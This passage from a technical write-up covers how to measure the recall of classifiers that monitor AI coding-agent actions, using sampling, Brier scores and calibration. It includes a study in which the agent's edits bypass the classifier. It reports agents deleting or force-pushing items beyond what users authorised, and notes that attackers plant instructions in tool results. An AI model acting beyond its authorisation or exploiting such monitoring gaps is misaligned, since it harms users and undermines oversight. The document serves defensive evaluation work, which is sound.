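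Importance sampling takes this further by giving every action its own chance of selection. Let qᵢ be the probability that a single draw selects action i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the action is a miss and 0 otherwise. After n independent draws, the estimated number of misses is

M̂ = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the n draws

An action that is twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much, so the estimate is correct on average for any choice of probabilities above zero. Its variance is

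(1/n) × (Σ zᵢ/qᵢ − M²), summed over all unflagged actions

where M is the true number of misses. The ideal would be to draw only misses, but a developer who could do that wouldn't need the sample. In practice, they make qᵢ larger for actions with higher scores.

Misses with very low scores have a tiny qᵢ, so each adds a very large term to the variance. Suppose 3,000 draws are split evenly between the two groups above. The standard error is then 153 misses, compared with 333 for a simple random sample of the same size, and the 33 low-scoring misses account for 92% of the variance. The estimate is correct on average over repeated tests, but most developers run only one, and in about 95% of tests the sample contains none of those 33 misses. The developer then estimates about 300 misses, with an apparent standard error of only 42, and reports a recall of 67%. In the other 5%, the sample contains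 at least one of them, each counted as 660 misses, and the estimated recall falls below 40%.

The sample also gives only a weak upper bound on the number of misses. After 1,500 labels from the low-scoring group with no harmful actions found, the one-sided 95% bound still allows 1,975 misses there. Adding the 300 misses near the threshold gives a lower bound on recall of 21%, compared with 38% from 3,000 clean labels spread over all unflagged actions. A developer who wants a lower bound on recall should therefore use most of the labels on low-scoring actions, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

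*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified sampling with importance sampling. Each stratum (a group of similar cases) gets a number of labels proportional to its size, and importance sampling is used to pick the cases within it. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one-ninth the mean squared error of 100 random labels. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and the combined method did better. But on another digit dataset, importance sampling alone beat the combined method.

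They prove exactly when the combination does better, but the conditions depend on variances within the strata, which nobody knows before labelling. They also estimate the overall error rate, which includes false alarms, whereas calculating recall requires the number of misses. The lowest error rate in their experiments was 0.44%, about 13 times the rate of misses among unflagged actions in the invented example. With the two score groups above as strata, proportional allocation would give the 9,000 near-threshold actions only 27 of 3,000 labels, and the developer would be lucky to find even one miss among those 27.

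A developer can define strata without the detector's own score. Auto mode gives yes-or-no verdicts, but the actions that its fast filter flags and its reasoning step then clears form a stratum. At the rates Anthropic reported in March, this stratum contains about 8% of real calls and 61% of the misses on overeager actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer would find one miss per 780 labels there, compared with one per 13,900 among the actions that the filter let through. Those actions still need a random sample, for the same reason that low-scoring actions do.

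A second model could also help if it sees information that the detector lacks, such as the results of the agent's tool calls. Training one on known harmful actions is less promising, because the detector already caught most of those. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem of finding false alarms among the trajectories that a safety monitor had flagged. The verified safe examples were trajectories that the monitor had accepted, and a model trained naively on these may learn to repeat the monitor's decisions. In the paper's four test settings, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false, and sorting the alarms by the monitor's score didn't separate the false ones from the genuine ones. The flagged group therefore needs labels too, and a detector's score may be a poor guide to where its errors are.

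### LASER and SCARCE

Some newer methods use a model's internal representations to look for rare failures. OpenAI says its LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers and reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so the name suggests a loop in which a simple classifier picks promising conversations, a reasoning model judges them, and the classifier learns from the judgements. Such a search could find many more misses than random sampling, but the number of misses alone wouldn't give the miss rate. To calculate recall, the developer would need to know each action's chance of being selected, and every action would need a chance above zero.

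Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, try to estimate the rate itself by building on subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten gets close to failure, one in ten of those gets closer still, and one in ten of those fails, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Each step is common enough to estimate from a modest sample. The classical method needs a hand-written formula for how close a case is to failure. SCARCE replaces that formula with a distance measured in the model's learned representations.

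On misread handwritten digits, where Wang and colleagues could check the answer by brute force, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with the classical method. They then applied SCARCE to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety rules, using the internal states of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The mean relative error against reference values was 2.6% when at least one case in 1,000 was adversarial. However, those values had an average uncertainty of about 28% either way, so agreement with them doesn't show that the estimates were accurate to within 2.6%.

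SCARCE may not carry over from Llama Guard to a harmful-action detector, because detecting a jailbreak prompt is very different from detecting an overeager deletion. The distance it uses has to track the real danger. If the detector represents an unauthorised force-push almost exactly as it represents an authorised one, the missed action will look far from failure, and a chain of steps towards the known failures may never reach it. A developer could test this by hiding known misses in ordinary traffic and checking whether SCARCE recovers the right number. Until someone does, it is safer to use the method to find cases to label than to estimate the reported recall.

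### Label errors among unflagged actions

All these estimates assume correct labels. In the unflagged group, even a low labelling error rate can greatly distort the estimate, because almost every action is harmless and could be wrongly labelled harmful. Suppose the labeller wrongly calls one harmless action in 1,000 harmful. Among the 3,000 unflagged actions, that adds about three false misses to the one real one, which raises the estimated total from 333 misses to 1,332 and lowers estimated recall from 64% to 31%. Among the 400 harmless actions in the flagged group, the same error rate adds less than one false label, which has little effect on the estimate.

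Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let a be the share of actions labelled harmful, f the labeller's false-positive rate and s the labeller's recall:

corrected share = (a − f) / (s − f)

The numerator subtracts the labeller's expected false positives, and the denominator corrects for harmful actions the labeller overlooks. With 4 harmful labels in 3,000, f = 0.1% and s = 90%, the corrected share is 0.037%, or about 370 misses. Recall is then 62%, close to the original estimate.

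The correction needs an extremely accurate value of f. If f were 0.07% instead, the corrected recall would be 46%, and at 0.13% it would be 94%. At 0.14%, the formula gives a negative number of misses. Testing the labeller on 10,000 actions known to be harmless would estimate f with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, which is as large as the quantity the developer is trying to measure.

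The labeller's recall, s, is also hard to estimate, because the developer would probably measure it on known harmful actions, and the detector's misses may be harder to recognise. If the labeller spots 90% of typical harmful actions but only 45% of those the detector missed, the corrected number of misses is half the true number.

Removing reviewers' errors is usually better than correcting for them afterwards. A second person can recheck every unflagged action that the first called harmful, four in this example. Both reviewers should have the full session and, where possible, ask the user what they had authorised. Rechecking takes almost no work and removes most of the harmless actions wrongly labelled harmful, but it can only lower the count of misses.

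To find the harmful actions that the first labeller overlooked, a second labeller has to label the same sample independently, including the actions that the first called harmless. The overlap between their findings then gives a rough estimate of how many both overlooked. Suppose that, after discussion of the disputed cases, the first labeller had found 12 truly harmful actions and the second 10, with 8 in common. The second labeller found 8 of the first one's 12, a recall of two thirds. Dividing the second labeller's 10 by this recall suggests a total of 15, one more than the 14 that the two found between them. This assumes that the two make their errors independently. If both find the obvious cases and overlook the subtle ones, the estimated total will be too low, which is especially likely when the labellers are two copies of one language model. With only one or two harmful actions in the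 sample, the overlap is too small for any such estimate.

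## The Brier score and its relation to recall

Recall treats all misses alike. At a threshold of 0.5, a harmful action that scores 0.49 counts as one miss, and so does one that scores 0.001, although only the 0.49 is a near miss. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, grades the scores themselves and needs no threshold. It is the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome:

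Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the score of action i, read as the probability that the action is harmful, and yᵢ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A harmful action that scores 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one that scores 0.2 adds 0.64. A lower Brier score is better, but a low one doesn't imply high recall. When harmful actions are rare, a detector that misses all of them can have a better Brier score than one that catches them all.

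### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose an action has a probability q of being harmful, given everything the detector can see. For the request to "clean up old branches", q lies somewhere between 0 and 1, because the user may or may not have meant the remote branches. If the detector reports a score s, its expected squared error is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The detector can't change q(1 − q), and (s − q)² is zero only when s equals q, so reporting anything other than the true probability makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

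The Brier score penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. If the event is a destructive command, most developers would prefer the detector that reports 25%, but the Brier score favours the one that reports 0%.

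The term q(1 − q) also means that even a detector that predicts every case's true probability has a positive Brier score on ambiguous cases. Hoessly compares three populations in which half the outcomes are positive. Perfect predictions score 0.25 if every case has a true probability of 0.5, about 0.17 if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0 if every true probability is either 0 or 1. Readers therefore can't compare the Brier scores two companies report on their own test sets, even at the same prevalence, because one set may contain more ambiguous requests.

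### Calibration and Murphy's decomposition

A detector is calibrated if 30% of the actions it scores at 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines as the average gap between a score and the frequency of positive cases among inputs with that score. To estimate it, developers group actions into bins by score and compare each bin's mean score with the fraction of its actions that are harmful.

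Calibration is only part of what the Brier score measures. In 1973 Murphy, who later reconstructed Finley's tornado counts, split it into three terms. Group the actions by score, so that group k contains nₖ actions with score sₖ, of which a share oₖ are harmful. Write p for the overall prevalence. By the same algebra as above, the mean squared error within a group is (sₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaged over the groups, oₖ(1 − oₖ) equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of the oₖ around p. This gives

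Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/n) × Σ nₖ(sₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/n) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − p)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the detector's scores separate groups with different rates of harm. Uncertainty depends only on the prevalence p and equals the Brier score of a detector that gives every action probability p.

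That constant detector is the natural baseline for the skill score:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p)) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A skill score of 100% means no errors, and 0% means no improvement on the constant. At a prevalence of 1%, the constant has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector that assigned a probability of zero to every action, and so missed every harmful one, would score 0.0100.

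### A better Brier score with no recall

Two more hypothetical detectors score a set of actions, 1% of which are harmful. Detector A gives every action a score of 0.01. Detector B gives 0.9 to every harmful action, 0.6 to 3% of the harmless ones, and 0.01 to the other harmless ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at threshold 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| FPR at threshold 0.5 | 0% | 3% |
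| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0109 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0109 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Skill score | 0% | −10% |
| Brier score on harmful actions only | 0.9801 | 0.0100 |
| Brier score on harmless actions only | 0.0001 | 0.0109 |

Detector A is useless but has a better Brier score than B. The decomposition shows that B's only problem is calibration. B's resolution equals the uncertainty, the highest possible value, because every harmful action scores above every harmless one. Recalibrating B by changing 0.9 to 1 and the other two scores to 0 would reduce its Brier score to zero.

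Calibration doesn't remove the problem in general, though. Suppose detector C gives half of the harmful actions a score of 1 and everything else about 0.005. Detector D gives 0.5 to all the harmful actions and to an equal number of harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, and C has a slightly better Brier score (0.00497, against 0.00500 for D). But at a threshold of 0.5, C's recall is only 50%, while D has a recall of 100% and an FPR of 1%.

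The last two rows of the table show why the overall score hides missed harm. It is a weighted average of the two class scores:

Brier score = p × unsafe-class score + (1 − p) × safe-class score

For B, this is 0.01 × 0.0100 + 0.99 × 0.0109. Harmful actions can add at most p, or 0.01, to the total, however badly a detector scores them. B's false alarms on 3% of the harmless actions add 0.0107, which is more than A's penalty for missing every harmful action.

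The ranking also depends on the prevalence. With the same class scores, B would have the better total in any test set with more than 1.1% harmful actions. A developer could therefore reverse the result by adding a few harmful cases. Publishing the two class scores separately avoids this because readers can combine them at whatever prevalence they expect. For error costs, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) likewise recommends measuring the error rates on the test data as it is and then weighting them by the class frequencies expected in deployment.

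### From the Brier score to error rates

For a yes-or-no detector, if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, each error has a squared error of 1 and each correct verdict has 0, so

Brier score = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR

When a detector outputs only 0 or 1, its Brier score is the share of its verdicts that are wrong, or 1 minus accuracy. Like accuracy, it can favor a detector that misses every unsafe action when such actions are rare. With auto mode's FNR of 17% and FPR of 0.4%, and a hypothetical prevalence of 0.1%, the Brier score would be 0.0042, compared with a better (lower) score of 0.0010 for a detector that never flags anything.

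If the 0.4% FPR comes from 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, the 95% interval for the Brier score runs from about 0.0029 to 0.0054, and the harmless actions also account for almost all of its width. With the same FPR, auto mode would score 0.0040 if it caught every harmful action and 0.0050 if it caught none. Both values are inside the interval, so the Brier score couldn't distinguish perfect recall from zero recall, even though the recall measured on the 52 harmful actions rules out both.

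In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) also describe a more lenient way to score a yes-or-no test, which replaces each verdict with the proportion of positives among the cases that received it. For auto mode at 0.1% prevalence, a block would become a probability of 17% and an approval would become 0.017%. The Brier score would then drop to 0.00086, giving a skill score of 14%, even though no verdict would change. The Brier score of a yes-or-no detector thus depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent its verdicts.

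For detectors with real scores, the Brier score adds up the errors at every possible threshold. Consider a harmless action with score s. The detector flags it at every threshold t up to s. If we charge 2t for a false alarm at threshold t, the total charge is the integral of 2t from 0 to s, which is s², the squared error. The detector misses a harmful action with score s at every threshold above s. Charging 2(1 − t) for each miss gives (1 − s)², again the squared error. Averaging over all the actions gives

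Brier score = 2 × ∫ [t(1 − p)FPR(t) + (1 − t)p FNR(t)] dt, for t from 0 to 1

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work from 1966. (The theorem in the main text omits the factor of 2, which appears in the appendix proof.) The integral explains how A could beat B. B's loss from errors is greater than A's only at thresholds between about 0.25 and 0.6, but its disadvantage there outweighs its advantage at all other thresholds.

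The unsafe-class score also puts a limit on the FNR at any single threshold. A harmful action that the detector misses at threshold t scored below t, so its squared error is more than (1 − t)². The average over all harmful actions must then be at least FNR(t) × (1 − t)², which gives

FNR(t) ≤ unsafe-class score / (1 − t)²

For example, an unsafe-class Brier score of 0.05 means that the detector misses at most 20% of harmful actions at a threshold of 0.5 and at most 6.2% at a threshold of 0.1.

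If a developer publishes only the overall score, readers know that the unsafe-class score is at most the overall score divided by p, so the best available bound is

FNR(t) ≤ Brier score / (p(1 − t)²)

For B at a threshold of 0.5, this gives an upper bound on the FNR of 0.0109 / (0.01 × 0.25), or 436%, which is uninformative because an FNR cannot exceed 100%. At any low prevalence, a detector needs a skill score of about 75% to bring the bound below 100% at this threshold, and about 97.5% to guarantee 90% recall. A detector with a published skill score of 70%, which would be very good for rare events, could therefore still have zero recall at a threshold of 0.5.

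A developer who has the harmful test cases can count the misses directly, so the bound never improves on the measured FNR. The unsafe-class score is more useful as a measure of safety margin. If a detector catches all 50 harmful actions with scores near 0.55, its unsafe-class score is about 0.20. If the scores are near 0.95, it is about 0.0025. Recall is 100% in both cases, but a small drop in scores would make the first detector miss many harmful actions. A detector can do well on both recall and the unsafe-class score by giving every action a high score, so the safe-class score should be reported too.

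### Choosing the threshold from costs

The charges in the integral correspond to a choice about costs. Suppose a false block costs F and a missed harmful action costs M, and an action has a calibrated score s. Allowing it has an expected cost of s × M, and blocking it has one of (1 − s) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

s ≥ F / (F + M)

The best threshold is therefore F/(F + M). A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed harmful action is as bad as a false block. If a false block wastes one minute and a missed deletion takes eight hours to repair, the threshold should be 1/481, or about 0.2%. F and M also differ between actions, so a developer might set a lower threshold for commands that touch a production database than for edits to a scratch folder.

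This rule needs scores that are calibrated in real use. A detector calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are harmful will greatly overstate the risk in ordinary traffic. If harmful and harmless actions each look the same in both places and only their proportions differ, the correction is

odds in real use = odds from the score × (odds of harm in real use / odds of harm in the test set)

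At a prevalence of 0.1% in real use, a score of 0.9 means a probability of only about 0.9%. The cost-based threshold of 0.2% corresponds to 0.68 on the detector's original scale. A developer who ignored the correction and set the threshold at 0.002 on that scale would block almost everything. According to Flores and colleagues, picking the threshold with the lowest measured cost amounts to recalibrating the scores. This needs no formula, but with only a few dozen harmful examples the measured optimum can easily be wrong.

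Costs can be used to judge yes-or-no detectors as well. Ferrer recommends the normalised expected cost, which divides the detector's cost by that of the cheaper of two trivial policies, blocking everything or allowing everything:

normalised cost = (p × FNR × M + (1 − p) × FPR × F) / min(p × M, (1 − p) × F)

A value above 1 means the trivial policy is better. For auto mode at 0.1% prevalence, with a miss counted as 480 times as bad as a false block, the value is 0.18. Across the 8% to 30% interval for the miss rate, it ranges from about 0.09 to 0.31. Auto mode is better than allowing everything if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false block. Its fast filter alone is the better choice if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad. These numbers depend on the invented prevalence, but they are much more useful to a release committee than a Brier score of 0.0042.

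### The dispute over implausible thresholds

Assel and colleagues argue that the Brier score shouldn't be used to judge whether a medical test is useful. Their main example is a cancer operation in which 20% of patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but leaving cancer in place can be fatal. One test has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 50%, and the other has a recall of 50% and an FPR of 5%. Doctors would want the first test, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.41 compared with 0.14. If the prediction for each test result is the observed frequency of cancer instead of 0 or 1, the gap narrows to 0.139 against 0.117, but the order stays the same. Treating all patients scores 0.80, and treating none scores 0.20.

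The same thing happened with two models that ranked patients equally well but were miscalibrated in opposite directions. The one that overestimated risk had a Brier score of 0.171, and the one that underestimated it had a better score of 0.154.

Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit, which counts the cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how much they matter:

net benefit = p × recall − (1 − p) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

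The threshold t represents how bad a missed case is relative to an unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 5%, a missed case is 19 times as bad, and the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169, compared with 0.098 for the specific one. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers can look up the value at the threshold they would choose. A later paper, *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025), still favours net benefit and makes a similar case against the F score, which combines precision and recall.

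Flores and colleagues accept that the rankings are wrong but attribute this to the range of thresholds. The ordinary Brier score averages over every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that no doctor would use. They instead average only over a plausible range, from a to b. They raise every score below a to a, lower every score above b to b, and compute the Brier score of these clipped scores. They then subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same clipping, and divide the difference by b − a.

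In Assel and colleagues' example, with thresholds from 5% to 20%, the bounded Brier score is 0.12 for the sensitive test and about 0.18 for the specific one. Lower scores are better, so this is the order doctors want. The bounded score also corrects the ranking of detectors A and B. If a developer considers a miss between 4 and 49 times as bad as a false block, the threshold should be between 0.02 and 0.2, and the bounded score over that range is 0.0178 for A and 0.0065 for B.

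Flores and colleagues also tested the bounded score on a large breast cancer dataset. Guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a certain risk, but disagree on whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned for decisions at 2% had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the alternatives (0.0415 against 0.0263), but the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662). A hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the model that did best for its treatment decisions.

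Most of the original objection therefore no longer applies once the range is bounded. Flores and colleagues still object to averaging net benefit over thresholds, because it holds the benefit of a correct treatment fixed even when patients weigh the side effects differently. But a release decision concerns one threshold or a few settings, so it can use expected cost or net benefit at those settings without averaging. The bounded score suits a detector whose customers set their own thresholds better. Developers should fix its range before the test, since trying several would let them pick the most flattering one. The bounded score also ignores how far a score falls outside the range. With an upper limit of 0.2, a harmful action that scores 0.21 counts the same as one that scores 0.99.

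The ordinary Brier score is a particularly poor guide when a miss is far worse than a false block. Thresholds below 1%, where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false block, make up only one hundredth of the range it averages over. Log loss, a related score that uses the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, puts more weight on such extreme thresholds, but a single harmful action with a score of 0 makes the log loss infinite.

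### When reasoning improves accuracy but lowers recall

An average measure and recall at a strict setting can also give conflicting results for real models. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models classify better if they reason before answering. The models had to recognise unsafe text or find claims that a source didn't support. Chegini and colleagues used the model's probability for the answer "unsafe" as its score and set the threshold so that the FPR was at most 1%.

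A version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety classification had an average recall of 40.0% at this setting without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning generally improved accuracy across the models tested. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version had a recall of 76.9% but a false-positive rate of 15.3%.

The likely cause is overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, a model first gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. A threshold high enough to exclude such false alarms also excludes most of the unsafe texts. Without reasoning, the errors tended to have intermediate scores, so a higher threshold could filter them out.

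Chegini and colleagues don't report Brier scores, but these might not have revealed the problem. When nearly all predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the Brier score is close to the error rate, and the error rate fell.

Recall at a fixed FPR also depends on how the score is obtained. Chegini and colleagues asked another model, QwQ-32B, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Without reasoning, its average recall at 1% FPR was 10.0% with the stated numbers and 30.6% with the probabilities of the answer words. On five of the nine safety test sets, the stated numbers gave a recall of zero, probably because the model used too few distinct values to set a precise threshold.

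Reasoning didn't always hurt. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores from both modes gave 79.2%. None of these tests involved agent actions, where working out what the user authorised may need more reasoning than recognising abusive text does. Auto mode's figures don't show whether reasoning helps with agent actions, because the fast filter and the full pipeline have very different FPRs. A developer could find out by comparing detectors with and without reasoning at the same FPR.

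### Estimating recall without labels

If a detector is calibrated, its scores contain an estimate of its own misses. Of 1,000 actions that score 0.002, two should be harmful on average, and if the detector allows all 1,000, it should miss about two. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, use this to estimate recall for a deployed model when nobody has labelled its recent data:

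expected catches = sum of the scores of all flagged actions

expected misses = sum of the scores of all allowed actions

estimated recall = expected catches / (expected catches + expected misses)

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) applies the same sums to astronomical objects whose true class is unknown. Kivimäki and colleagues also derive a full probability distribution for the recall, treating each action as an independent coin toss with a probability given by its score.

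In the invented sampling example, the detector flagged 1,000 of a million actions and allowed the other 999,000. Suppose the flagged actions all score 0.6 and the allowed ones all score 1 in 3,000. The expected number of catches is then 600 and the expected number of misses is 333, so the estimated recall is 64%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 67%. This interval is much narrower than the 24% to 99% obtained by labelling 4,000 of these actions by hand, but it is valid only if the scores are exactly calibrated.

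Suppose instead that the allowed actions scored 1 in 10,000, although 1 in 3,000 are harmful. The sums would then give a recall of 86%, with an interval of about 83% to 88%, which excludes the true 64%. Yet the scores would be wrong by only 0.02 percentage points, adding about 0.0002 to the expected calibration error. Most developers would regard an error that small as excellent. Kivimäki and colleagues measure calibration with 20 bins that hold equal numbers of cases. With a million actions, each bin would hold 50,000, so all 1,000 flagged actions would share a bin with 49,000 allowed ones. To check that the allowed actions are calibrated closely enough, the developer would have to label many thousands of them, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

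A change in the traffic can also bias the recall estimate. If harmful actions became ten times as common but otherwise stayed the same, the detector would still catch 64% of them. But it would flag far more actions, each counted as 0.6 of a catch, while the sum for the allowed actions would hardly change. The estimate would therefore rise to 92%, and the developer's dashboard would show the detector improving during a wave of attacks.

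The most serious problem for a safety report is that this method can't find harmful actions that the detector scores near zero. If the detector treats "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push and gives the action a score of 0.001, that miss adds only 0.001 to the expected misses. The method counts harm only when the detector allows an action but gives it a score well above zero.

Adding a few labels helps, and *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) describes how to combine them with the scores of many unlabelled cases. It warns that a single label can change the result a lot at the extremes of the score distribution. Most allowed actions are at the low extreme, so one unexpected harmful label there could completely change the estimated recall.

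The method is safer for estimating precision, where the estimate is the average score of the flagged actions. An error of 0.02 percentage points in that average makes no practical difference, and the flagged group is small enough for people to check. The recall estimate may be useful as an alarm that prompts people to sample and label recent traffic, but a release report shouldn't present it as a measurement.

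### When to report a Brier score

A release report should include a Brier score if someone will use the detector's scores as probabilities. For example, customers may set their own thresholds, or a product may send uncertain actions to a person and block only the near-certain ones. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, such as the one in Claude Code, the Brier score adds no information to the FNR and FPR reported with their counts.

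The report should give the two class scores first, each with its number of cases and an interval. Hoessly suggests bootstrap intervals. Here the bootstrap should resample harmful and harmless actions separately, and it should resample whole scenarios if the cases are related. For the invented detector with 50 harmful and 10,000 harmless test actions, the entry might be: "Unsafe-class Brier score 0.13 (50 actions, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.20); safe-class Brier score 0.006 (10,000 actions, 0.005 to 0.007)." A developer who also reports an overall score should state the prevalence used to combine the class scores and the score of a constant prediction at that prevalence. If the detector will be used across a range of thresholds, the bounded score for that range is more informative than the overall score.

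None of these scores can replace recall and the FPR at the release threshold. With so few harmful cases, the developer can also publish the detector's score for each one. Readers can use these 50 scores to calculate the recall at any threshold and the unsafe-class Brier score, and to see which misses scored just below the release threshold and which scored near zero.

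## Coverage gaps: harmful actions the measured recall does not include

A detector with 83% recall on its test set may stop far less than 83% of the harm in real use, even if the developer ran the test fairly and calculated the interval correctly. Some harmful actions run without reaching the detector. Others reach it but are of a kind the test set doesn't contain, so nobody knows how often the detector catches them. A developer can usually count the actions that skip the detector, but harm that nobody thought to test for is much harder to measure.

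### End-to-end recall

End-to-end recall is the share of all harmful actions that the deployed system stops. If only the detector can stop them, it is a product of two factors:

end-to-end recall = share of harmful actions that reach the detector × recall on those actions

A harmful action that never reaches the detector counts as a miss. If 90% of harmful actions reach a detector that catches 83% of them, end-to-end recall is 75%. Improving the detector can't raise end-to-end recall above 90%.

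The first factor is a share of the harmful actions, which may differ greatly from the share of all actions. A product that sends only 7% of its actions to the detector could still have high end-to-end recall if nearly all the harmful actions are in that 7%.

### An independent test of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, measured both factors for auto mode in April 2026. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The goal was always clear, but most prompts left the scope vague, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". There were always similar items nearby that the user had no right to touch. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many items they could match, and whether the environment was low-impact or high-impact.

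Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran each prompt once in an isolated container with simulated systems. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. Ji and colleagues counted an action as harmful if it affected anything outside the items the prompt authorised.

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
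| File edits that skipped it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The end-to-end false-negative rate (FNR) was 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% from a bootstrap that resampled whole prompts. The classifier did not evaluate 36.8% of the actions, because they were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review.

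End-to-end recall is the share of harmful actions that reached the classifier multiplied by the classifier's recall on them. Of the 142 harmful actions, 91 (64%) reached the classifier, which blocked 27 of those (29.7%), so end-to-end recall was 19%. A perfect classifier would have raised it only to 64%. If auto mode had sent every edit to the existing classifier, and the classifier had blocked the same share of the added edits, end-to-end recall would have been about 30%. The classifier's misses therefore lowered end-to-end recall more in this test than the unchecked edits did.

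The classifier blocked 30% of the harmful actions it judged and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these prompts a block was almost no evidence of harm. In the high-impact environments, auto mode blocked more of both. Part of the reason may be that the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's tool calls, so it can't look up who owns a job. Anthropic accepts this limitation because attackers also plant instructions in tool results.

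Auto mode also made little difference to how many whole tasks the agent finished safely. It finished 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. Each task was run only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Where the unseen edits came from

Of the 51 harmful edits, 49 came from the task of deleting stored files. Only 42% of the harmful actions in that task reached the classifier, compared with 97% in the other three tasks combined. The overall 64% is a weighted average of these two rates, so a different mix of tasks would have changed it.

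The 36.8% also depends on how Ji and colleagues built the simulation. The project folder contained files that represented the state of the simulated systems, so editing one counted as deleting the stored items. In many real projects, the items would be on a remote storage service, and editing a local file wouldn't affect them. Ji and colleagues argue that the gap matters where project files do control live systems, as in infrastructure-as-code, where files in a repository define a company's servers. That seems right, but the 36.8% shouldn't be applied to ordinary coding.

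Anthropic lets these edits through because people can review them in version control. That is a good reason for source code that a colleague will read before release, but a weaker one for a file that takes effect immediately. Most of the gap remains. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which was written after the August change of default, edits in the working directory still skip the classifier, except for those to a small set of protected paths such as Claude's own configuration.

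#### How the actions were labelled

A fixed rule determined which items each prompt authorised. Claude Opus then read the conversation and judged whether each action stayed within that set. A human annotator independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

All six disagreements were about file edits. If edits made up the same share of the 50 as of the full set, there were about 18 edits, and the two labellers disagreed on about a third of them. If a third of the 51 harmful edits were really harmless, the end-to-end FNR would fall only from 81% to 78%, but the share of harmful actions reaching the classifier would rise from 64% to 73%. The high miss rate is therefore fairly robust to these disagreements, but the size of the routing gap is less certain.

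Ji and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and with 88% raw agreement on a harmful-or-harmless label it can't exceed about 0.76. The reported value would fit if they compared all four outcomes in the confusion matrix. Some of the agreement would then be automatic, because those outcomes include whether auto mode blocked the action, which is in the log and needs no judgement.

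#### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

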